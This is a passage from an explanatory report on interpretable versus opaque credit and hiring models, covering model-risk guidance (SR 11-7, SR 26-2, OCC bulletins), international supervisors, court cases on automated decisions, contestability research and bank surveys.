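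The biggest difference is in the design. An EBM with 30 inputs and ten pairs of inputs has 30 graphs and ten heat maps, and a validator can look at all 40 and ask why each has the shape it does. For the thousand trees, the lender would probably supply charts of each input's average effect, which can mislead. Suppose high debt lowers tenants' scores by 20 points and raises homeowners' scores by 20. With equal numbers of each, the chart for debt is flat. The validator could split the chart by home ownership, but would first have to suspect that it mattered.

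Under SR 11-7, banks should also test extreme inputs. In the car lender's points table, anyone who spends over half their income on debt gets zero points, so 55% and 300% score the same. A reviewer can spot this in seconds and ask whether the lender has a separate limit for such cases. With the trees, someone would have to run the extreme cases through the model to see how it scores them.

The agencies called comparison with alternative approaches "a fundamental component of a sound modeling process". The file should therefore include the lender's test of interpretable models against opaque ones, whichever performed better.

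A readable model is much less helpful for checking the data. The lender knows how its approved borrowers repaid, but not how the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose the lender used to refuse everyone with two late payments except a few whom a branch manager knew to be reliable. Those few repaid well, so a new model may deduct too few points for late payments. The reviewer can see the deduction in the model's table, but needs the lender's records to find out how the branch manager affected the data.

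### Drift and outcomes

OCC (2011) divided validation into three parts: evaluating whether the design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Interpretability mostly helps with evaluating the design.

Monitoring looks for drift, a change in applicants or in the economy after the lender built the model. One common measure is the population stability index:

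PSI = Σ (now − then) × ln(now / then)

Here "then" and "now" are the shares of applicants in each band. Suppose that when the card company built its scorecard, 50% of applicants were in the best band for credit utilisation, 30% in the middle and 20% in the worst. A year later the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%, which gives an index of 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a figure above 0.1 deserves investigation and one above 0.25 may mean the company needs a new model.

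The company could calculate the same index if it used an opaque model, but the scorecard also shows how the shift affects scores. If the three bands are worth 69, 55 and 20 points, the shift lowers the average score by about seven points, so a reviewer can see how much of a fall in approvals is due to utilisation.

The index doesn't show whether the points are still right. To find out, the company has to wait for its loans to age and then compare actual defaults with predicted ones. With either kind of model, it can sort borrowers into bands and might find that those in the middle band default twice as often as predicted. It may then be able to correct one row of a scorecard, but it would probably have to retrain the trees. In both cases it has to test the new version before using it.

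### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit scoring models.

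| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | No size threshold | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A "complex" quantitative method, excluding simple arithmetic and rules with no such theory behind them |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not addressed | Excluded |
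| Banks that don't follow it | All banks "should ensure" their policies are consistent with it | No supervisory criticism |

SR 26-2 mentions interpretability once, in the passage on whether a model's design is sound. The agencies write that it may be important to evaluate the theory behind some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. This seems to help lenders with opaque models, because it offers another way to validate a model that has no theory to examine. It does not advise lenders to build interpretable models. The agencies don't define interpretability measures, so a lender could plausibly submit SHAP values. It could also use an EBM as the benchmark and investigate the applicants on whom the two models disagree.

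Under both texts, risk rises with a model's complexity, and SR 26-2 bases the rigour of testing on complexity and on how much the bank depends on the model. A points table should therefore need less testing than a model made of a thousand decision trees used for the same loans. But supervisors also care about losses, so they have a reason not to favour the simpler model automatically. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), written for banks and examiners, lists fewer mistaken refusals and fewer loans to people who can't repay among the benefits of machine learning.

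A very simple model might fall outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition of a model among the main changes. A scorecard fitted by regression rests on statistical theory, but a lender could argue that it isn't "complex". The lender would have a stronger case for excluding a table whose points a loan officer chose from experience, although SR 11-7 covered quantitative methods that relied on expert judgement.

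If a language model reads the bank statements and a points table makes the decision, SR 26-2 covers at most the table. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and said that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The lender therefore still needs to test the language model, but the guidance doesn't describe how.

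The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Such criticism is usually a written finding of a problem that the bank has to correct. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't object merely because a lender's file lacks interpretability measures. But if the lender can't work out why its model refused applicants, its adverse action notices may be inaccurate, and inaccurate notices violate the law.

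It's unclear how much will change in practice. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but the Government Accountability Office concluded it was in effect a rule. The piece welcomes the removal of a framework that didn't fit language models but objects that nothing replaced it. By June, regulators had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports.

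In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) took this as a sign that formal guidance would follow, and noted that the OCC had named "lack of explainability" as a governance challenge. The agencies appear not to have issued the request by early December 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a separate consultation in September. That consultation matters to lenders that buy their models, because SR 26-2 expects a bank to understand a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds the code.

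### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call AI. The bulletin's framework covers credit decisions among other uses and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC wrote it for examiners, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it.

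Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of nine factors that a bank may consider when it classifies the risk of a use. The others include the consequences of the decision, whether it is reversible, and how much the system does on its own. OCC (2026) says classification may depend on consequences and human oversight "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

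By that reasoning, a lender can't expect a low risk rating just because its model is readable. A points table that refuses loans automatically could be rated riskier than a language model that summarises meetings. For the lender whose language model fills in a form, an examiner would probably ask what happens when the model misreads rent as debt, who checks the form, and how quickly the lender can correct a refusal.

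Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework in *OCC's New AI Framework for Banks Leaves Borrowers Behind* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's three main objections: the framework doesn't address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, it omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

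The complaint about inconsistency seems fair. The OCC tells examiners that banks don't have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but according to Morrison Foerster's summary, the governance section suggests that boards and senior managers "may" establish one.

The criticism about unexplained refusals is partly right. The OCC acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, which include giving applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and US law already comes close to that. It also wants independent audits of lending models, which would add more. An auditor could repeat the lender's checks on a sample of refusal letters.

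Car finance companies that aren't banks deal mainly with state regulators. American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the state supervisors' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI.

### Supervisors outside the United States

Once the postponed duties in the EU's AI Act apply, Article 11 will require providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation before selling the systems or putting them into use. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, the tests and the arrangements for human oversight. Article 13 will require the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". An employer that buys a recruitment model must therefore receive enough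 information to use its rankings sensibly. Neither article requires a particular type of model, so the provider can use a post-hoc tool to supply this information.

The European Central Bank comes closest to preferring simpler models. In its 2025 guide to the internal models that banks use to calculate capital, it expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. A bank would struggle to meet the second condition if its model of a thousand trees beat an EBM by only 0.001 in AUC. The guide doesn't cover every model used to approve loans, but banks often use related models for calculating capital and approving loans.

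The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a more permissive paper in 2025. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues point out that existing rules on model risk often require explainability only implicitly, and that complex models may be unable to meet them. They also warn that post-hoc explanations can be inaccurate and unstable. But they would let banks accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance if the banks manage the risks properly. For capital calculations, they suggest that supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of exposure, or set a minimum for the capital requirements calculated with them. The paper is advice to regulators and doesn't bind banks.

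National supervisors mostly take a similar approach. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital requirements to manage all their models under five principles. A bank may count poor interpretability towards a model's complexity, which can lead to stricter controls. It can compensate for a model's weaknesses by adjusting the output or limiting the model's use. Canada's revised Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, covers AI and matches controls to each model's risk rating. Singapore's monetary authority proposed guidelines in November 2025 that also cover generative AI and agents. Firms would assess each use by its impact, complexity and how far they rely on it, and apply controls that include explainability where relevant.

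| Position | Texts |
|---|---|
| Complexity needs a justification | European Central Bank guide |
| Opaque models are acceptable with enough controls | Bank for International Settlements paper, UK principles, Canadian guideline, Singapore proposal, OCC framework |
| No preference stated, but the firm must document the model and make its output usable | AI Act Articles 11 and 13 |
| No preference stated, and no penalty for ignoring the guidance itself | SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13 |

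### Whether anyone has been penalised

No bank supervisor in these countries appears to have published a finding or penalty against a bank because the bank couldn't explain a model. This is weak evidence that supervisors don't care, because US examination reports are confidential. An examiner may have told a bank to replace or document an opaque model without anyone outside learning of it.

Data protection authorities have fined firms for failing to give customers meaningful reasons for automated refusals. In 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit score and a regular high income, and the bank gave only general information about its scoring when the customer asked why. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company about €492,000 over similar unexplained refusals. A readable model would have prevented these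 failures only if staff had used it to answer the customers' questions.

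## Defending an automated decision in court

Few disputes over automated decisions reach a judge. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) expect people and firms to settle most of them by negotiation. But both sides negotiate with a court's likely ruling in mind. A lawsuit also tests a model differently from a supervisor's examination, because the opponent chooses what to challenge.

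Most of the early rulings concern public bodies. In the United States, the constitutional right to due process requires a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. It binds governments but not private lenders, so a claim against a firm has to rest on something else, usually a statute on credit, employment or data protection. Firms can still learn from these rulings how judges react to a model that outsiders cannot check.

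### Getting past the pleading

Derek Mobley, the claimant in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading US case on hiring software, had little to put in his pleading, the document that begins a lawsuit by setting out what the claimant says the other side did wrong. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, he applied for 80 to 100 jobs from 2018 onwards at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every one turned him down. He is African American, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

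Mobley couldn't say which inputs had counted against him. The court dismissed his first complaint but in July 2024 allowed much of an amended one to proceed. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the rejection of candidates to its software. Because he had been rejected so often, she also found it plausible that the software disadvantaged groups he belonged to. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

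In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Mobley and four other applicants over forty could invite others over forty to join the age claim. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, but Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court treated the recommendation system as a single "unified policy". Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The decision is preliminary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that courts examine such groups more strictly once the parties have exchanged evidence.

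In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from unintended effects, as HR Dive reports, but the court disagreed. In June the court also refused to dismiss claims under California law, and in July it refused to let Workday appeal the age question before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings don't establish that any of Mobley's allegations are true. As Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a court ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether he would have a claim if his allegations were true. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the software discriminated.

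An opaque model gives a company limited protection when a complaint is filed, because a pattern of rejections can be enough to support the claim. A readable model can help either side. Suppose an employer's points table deducts ten points for a degree earned more than twenty years ago. A rejected 55-year-old applicant who learns of this rule can quote it in the complaint. If the table scores only a required licence, relevant experience and a skills test, the same applicant has much less to quote, and a lawyer who sees the table may advise against suing.

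### Disclosure and trade secrets

Once a US case survives the pleading stage, each side has to hand over relevant evidence. Defendants often object that the model is a trade secret, and that argument succeeded in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The developer of COMPAS would not reveal how the tool weighed its inputs, so Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy.

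The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds and would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. It also ruled that a COMPAS score may not determine a sentence, and that future reports must warn judges that the method is secret and that studies suggest it overrated the risk posed by minority offenders. Górski reads the case as accepting an unexplained score where the decision has a separate rationale. A lender whose model refuses people automatically has no separate rationale.

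The Houston school district used EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS, to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its code secret even from the district. When teachers and their union sued, their expert got limited access but couldn't reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. It rejected a separate claim that the system was too irrational to use.

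The Houston judge reasoned that if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to end the policy and let SAS keep its code secret. The district settled later that year, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. A private employer in the US owes its staff no due process, but if it buys a secret model, it too has to defend decisions it can't check, and its supplier has little reason to help.

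Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell, and when people asked why, the state called the formula a trade secret. A federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula, which came from an ordinary regression. The claimants' side examined it and found that the state had discarded most of its records before fitting it because the data were so poor. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the court held that the state had violated due process, both because the formula was unreliable and because the notices didn't explain the cuts well enough for people to challenge them.

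The Dutch government had a different reason for secrecy. Its SyRI system linked records from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the government said that people who knew the risk indicators would adapt their behaviour. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had disclosed so little that the court couldn't establish how complex the model was, and the judges found the system too hard to verify. Even a points table would have failed for the same reason if the government had kept it secret. The judges were also concerned that SyRI might discriminate, since the government had used it only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

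The Amsterdam rulings matter more to firms because they apply the GDPR to private companies. Uber had blocked several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Ola, another ride-hailing company, gave drivers fraud scores and automatically deducted money from their pay. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that several of these practices were automated decisions. Uber said its staff had reviewed the blocks, but the court found the review little more than symbolic. The court also did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the main factors and their weights. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had still told two drivers too little and owed €584,000 in penalty payments.

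According to Górski, the appeal court required only the weights used across all cases, not those for the individual driver. Such overall weights can mislead. In Górski's example, a model gives income half the weight overall but refuses a particular person because of their credit history. The EU Court of Justice's later ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria probably requires more than overall weights. A firm with a points table can easily provide both the overall weights and the individual's, because the whole table and the person's own points fit on one page.

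A scoring table that fits on one page is also easy to disclose. Nobody needs weeks of access to a supplier's computers, and the experts won't argue about whether they can reproduce a score. But opponents can then see every row, including any the firm would struggle to defend.

### Expert evidence and proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert witness to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert for the car lender can add up the applicant's points in front of the judge, then focus on whether the points match past repayments. If the lender used a model made of a thousand decision trees, the expert must defend both the model and the tool that explains it. The opponent's expert can then run a different tool, which may well give different reasons for the decision, given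 how little such tools agreed in FinRegLab's tests.

A readable model also saves the opponent money, because an expert can concentrate on one suspicious row instead of having to rebuild the model. The firm loses any advantage it had from being able to afford more experts.

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert, for instance if a loan officer brings a printed score to court. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to the output itself. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published the proposal for public comment in August 2025. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that courts were already hearing such evidence without experts, especially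 in criminal cases.

The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. The draft note comes unusually close to a preference for models that people can follow. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the method hasn't been shown to be reliable. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system learned and by producing validation studies with a low error rate, so a well-tested opaque model could still qualify. A points table might need an expert too, because the draft defines AI to include any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals set by people.

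Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not law. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study instead of acting on it, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again in October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

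The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes instead to extend the hearsay rule to AI output, as summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court as proof that it is true. Neither proposal should affect the car lender much. It would usually present the score to show why it refused the loan, not to prove that the applicant would have defaulted. To prove that the score predicts default, it would need an expert anyway.

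### What the judge has to decide

Judges must answer the question raised by the claim, which is rarely whether the model is interpretable. How an interpretable model affects the answer depends on that question.

| Claim | Question for the court | What a readable model gives the firm | What it gives the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate US credit notice | Did the letter give the main reasons? | It can redo the sum | A wrong letter is easy to prove |
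| Missing explanation under the GDPR | Could the person understand how the firm used their data? | A short and complete answer | A way to spot wrong data |
| Unintended discrimination in hiring | Did a practice disadvantage a group without sufficient reason? | It can defend or remove one row | A specific row to attack |
| Intentional discrimination | Did the firm act because of a protected trait? | It can show that the trait wasn't an input | Evidence that the firm kept a row it knew was a proxy |

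A car-loan applicant may struggle to bring a claim of unintended discrimination because the federal rule on credit no longer recognises it, but the claim remains central in employment. There, a claimant generally has to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, lets claimants treat the whole process as one practice if they show that its parts can't be separated, so an opaque model may spare them some work. With a points table, they have to identify the row that causes the disparity, but they can do so because the table is readable.

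Suppose the employer that deducts points for old degrees interviews 30% of applicants under forty and 20% of older applicants. The claimant's expert rescores everyone without the row for degree age, and the rates become 29% and 27%. The row therefore accounts for eight points of the ten-point gap. The employer can then try to show that the age of a degree is a reasonable factor unrelated to the applicant's age, which will be difficult. If removing the row had instead left a gap of nine points, the employer would have had good evidence that the claimant was blaming the wrong factor.

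No published ruling appears to show a firm winning a case because its model was interpretable. Among these cases, the clearest win for a side that relied on a model was Wisconsin's in *Loomis*, where the model was secret, while Idaho lost with a formula that a statistician could read. These outcomes are weak evidence that interpretability doesn't help, because a firm that can show applicants exactly why it turned them down may never be sued, and settlements are often confidential. Still, a firm can't cite a precedent for the advantage, and its lawyers shouldn't promise that an interpretable model will help in court.

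### Whether a justification can replace an explanation

Three papers from 2026 argue that even a good explanation may not be enough. Górski points out that nobody asks a judge which neurons fired during a trial, and thinks a lender should likewise justify its decision instead of describing the computation. The lender would have to say why it considers each kind of data relevant, how it built its profile of the applicant and how it used that profile in the decision.

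The argument also applies to interpretable models, because the points table doesn't show why spending 55% of income on debt should earn no points.

A justification is arguably worth little unless it defends the reasons the lender acted on. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. But a language model can write a persuasive case for almost any refusal. Courts have long been wary of reasons supplied after the fact. In US discrimination cases, claimants can use evidence that an employer's stated reason was a pretext, even if that reason would have been sound. A lender that uses a points table has to defend the points it deducted and can't switch to a better argument later.

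### What it takes to overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask which evidence should, by a firm's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The strongest evidence would show that the applicant would have repaid. Failing that, the applicant could show that their true data didn't warrant a refusal. They prove that counterfactuals, LIME and the if-then rules from Anchors can't establish either. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances. If the approximation is close enough, this odd result means the model must be wrong about somebody with similar data, but it may still be right about this applicant.

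The proofs concern post-hoc methods, but a points table can leave the same gap. For example, the car lender's table might give 5 points for debt repayments under 30% of income and 12 points for 30–50%. An applicant with no late payments, three years at the same bank and repayments of 25% would score 30 + 10 + 5 = 45 and be refused. With repayments of 30–50%, the same person would score 52 and be approved. If more debt never makes a borrower safer, one of the two values must be wrong. The refusal was correct if the 12 should be 5 or less, but the lender should have approved the loan if the 5 should be at least 12.

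The applicant needs the lender's repayment data to find out which value is wrong. But because the model is readable, the odd pattern is certainly in the model and not in an imitation of it. The model also shows exactly how much each correction would change the score.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant shows that the lender used an incorrect figure and that the correct one would have led to approval. The paper would let people test alternative inputs on the model. With a points table they can do this on paper.
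- **Facts the model left out.** A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay. A readable model shows which facts it ignores, but the applicant and the firm still have to argue about how much a new fact should count.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The firm trains many models that it has no reason to rank below the one it used, and reports how many would have decided differently.

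The last of these applies to readable models too, since points tables that perform almost equally well can give different decisions for the same person. Suppose 70 of 100 such tables produce a refusal and 30 an approval. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the tables are wrong, and the paper uses this to calculate a minimum probability of error. That figure measures how unreliable the lender's way of choosing a model is for this applicant, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, all 70 tables that produced it are right, including the one the lender used. The split is a good reason for a person to review the refusal, but a weak reason to reverse it automatically.

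The paper argues that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, through the rights to contest a decision and to express a point of view. No court appears to have adopted this reading. Training a hundred models would also be expensive for a small lender, although fitting a hundred scorecards is cheap.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard, under which a person can contest a decision if they have enough information to show a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review. The odd debt row would meet that standard. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because a lawsuit applies both standards at different stages. Evidence of an odd row may get a claimant past the pleading stage and give them access to the lender's data, but they usually need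 more evidence to win.

Huang and Grote worry mainly that the firm chooses which counterfactual to reveal. In their example, a model would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer could truthfully tell him only about the experience, and he would never learn that he had grounds to complain. Checking each trait separately isn't enough, because a model might reject a woman who isn't white and accept her only if both traits changed. With five yes/no traits, there are 31 combinations to check.

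They would therefore let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit protects other people's privacy and makes the model harder to copy.

A points table largely removes this problem, because the applicant can work out every counterfactual without asking the firm. With five traits, the applicant would read five rows instead of asking 31 questions. But few firms would put race in the table, and asking any model what would have happened "if you had been white" is pointless if race isn't an input. The applicant has to recognise which input stands in for a missing trait, as the age of a degree can for a person's age, and ask about that input instead.

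Some errors also come from the data a model is given. In another of the paper's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. A counterfactual explanation might alert her to the error if it mentioned her debts, but not if it mentioned only her savings. Huang and Grote's simpler solution is for the bank to show her the data it holds, which works equally well whether the model is a points table or a thousand decision trees.

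Their hardest case is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The reasoning is sensible for most people, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the hospital used a points table, he could see how much his diet had added to his risk. To contest the result, he or a case worker would still need to know enough medicine to see why those points shouldn't apply to him.

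## Whether buyers and investors expect interpretable models

A car lender that can't count on help from the courts might still want an interpretable model because its business partners insist on one. Lenders can put the same pressure on a software company that sells credit scores. If they all refuse to buy scores they can't interpret, the company has to sell one they can, even if the law allows it to sell scores they can't.

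The best evidence that buyers and investors expect interpretable models would be contracts that require them, sales that vendors lost because their models were opaque, higher prices for interpretable models than for equally accurate opaque ones, or lower insurance premiums for firms that use interpretable models. The models firms already use are also evidence, although a bank may keep its scorecard out of habit or because it makes refusal letters easy to write. Survey answers from executives are weaker evidence, because executives can state a preference without acting on it, and vendors' claims that customers want their products are the weakest.

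By these standards, many lenders and some public agencies expect a model to come with reasons they can pass on, but few buyers seem to demand that the model itself be interpretable.

### What banks tell surveys

In June and July 2026, the research company FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries. The software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. Most of the results below come from Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), and the rest come from EconoTimes.

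| Answer | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Would use a black-box model if it performed better than an explainable one | 63% |
| Expect AI to make autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale by 2031 | 76% |
| Say AI already does so at their bank | 10% |
| Have fully operational, embedded governance for AI models | 18% |
| Have no dedicated policy on AI model risk | 26% |
| Cite regulatory or compliance concerns as a reason to limit autonomous decisions | 77% |

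The first answer is the most direct evidence that the market doesn't expect interpretable models. But the executives were asked about a black box that would bring "better performance, returns or liquidity". An executive could accept a black box on those terms and still choose the interpretable model when the two perform equally well, as they nearly did on the credit card data in TabArena. Liquidity is also mainly a matter for a bank's treasury, which doesn't have to send refusal letters. And EconoTimes writes that the executives "would consider" less transparent AI, which is weaker than saying they would use it.

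The 76% figure is weak evidence about interpretability, because lenders can also use a simple points table to refuse loans without human help. A UK survey suggests that banks will automate slowly. No more than 9% of firms expected to be using AI agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes. The two results are compatible, since agents are only one kind of AI and five years allows much more time for change than one.

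Both sponsors gain if banks worry about governance. SAS sells software for it and put a governance product on Microsoft's online marketplace in October 2026, according to a list of announcements beneath SAS (2026). Reports also differ on what the survey's most alarming figure measures. Gibson writes that 92% of respondents had at least one large language model outside formal governance, while EconoTimes writes "AI model". The difference matters because an unsupervised credit model would matter much more to a loan applicant than an unsupervised chatbot that drafts emails.

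SAS claims in its *Study* that the banks that win will be those that invest in explainability, among other things. But its survey with FT Longitude suggests that most banking executives would give up some explainability for a good enough return.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published the UK survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026, with no vendor involvement. Firms may have played down their problems because they were answering their own regulators. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full version.

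Generative AI made up 56% of the systems these firms reported. In the 2024 survey, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses (Lewis Silkin, 2024). The samples and categories differ, so the two figures don't measure an exact rise, but firms have clearly adopted models they can't interpret.

In the 2026 survey, 34% of firms cited limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside suppliers' AI, compared with 40% for information security and operational resilience. Yet suppliers' share of all systems rose from 33% to 39% in two years, and their share of the systems that firms considered highly material rose from 35% to 53%. "Limited transparency" may also refer to where a supplier stores data or what data it used for training, and an interpretable model would not resolve either concern.

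The 2024 survey included a more direct question about how well firms understood their AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Opaque language models would probably have spread more slowly over the next two years if this had worried firms enough to change what they bought.

US bankers seem to worry most about controls on AI. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, surveyed 230 banking professionals for its first-half 2026 index. EMARKETER's *Banks’ AI adoption is moving faster than their guardrails* reports that 36.1% named model governance and validation as the top barrier to expanding AI safely. An interpretable model would make part of that work easier, but hiring more validators would also help.

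Headlines about such surveys can mislead. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* explains that respondents chose the area of AI risk in which their bank was least prepared. Kill switches were the choice of 34% and reporting AI failures to regulators the choice of 38%, but those banks may still have something in place in these areas.

In research by SaaScada, which sells core banking systems, only 12% of respondents were very confident that their organisation could explain and justify AI-driven decisions to regulators, according to Financial IT's *Research*. SaaScada's president concludes that banks need better data and core systems. A bank could follow this advice and still run an opaque model, so the result is not clear support for interpretable models.

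### Consumer credit

Lenders' purchases show a stronger expectation of interpretability than the surveys do. US lenders have bought scorecards for decades, and the companies that sell credit scores have mostly used machine learning in ways that still produce reasons for a refusal. VantageScore, FICO's main rival, used machine learning to develop parts of its 4.0 score but kept the scorecard form. Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, builds scores with a neural network called NeuroDecision. It constrains the network so that each input can move the score in only one direction, which lets Equifax give lenders reason codes, the short phrases that go into an adverse action notice.

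NeuroDecision meets the demand for reasons without being an additive model. Other vendors put fewer limits on their models. Upstart, for instance, offers banks and credit unions models with more than a thousand inputs and gives the reasons for a refusal along with the decision. Lenders that buy such models have accepted explanations produced after the model has reached its decision.

Some banks have built interpretable models themselves. In 2022 staff at Wells Fargo released PiML, a free toolbox for building and testing them. Microsoft's software for explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, is also free. Because a bank can switch to an additive model without buying software, low sales of interpretable models don't prove that banks aren't using them. But a toolbox's release doesn't show how many loans depend on it.

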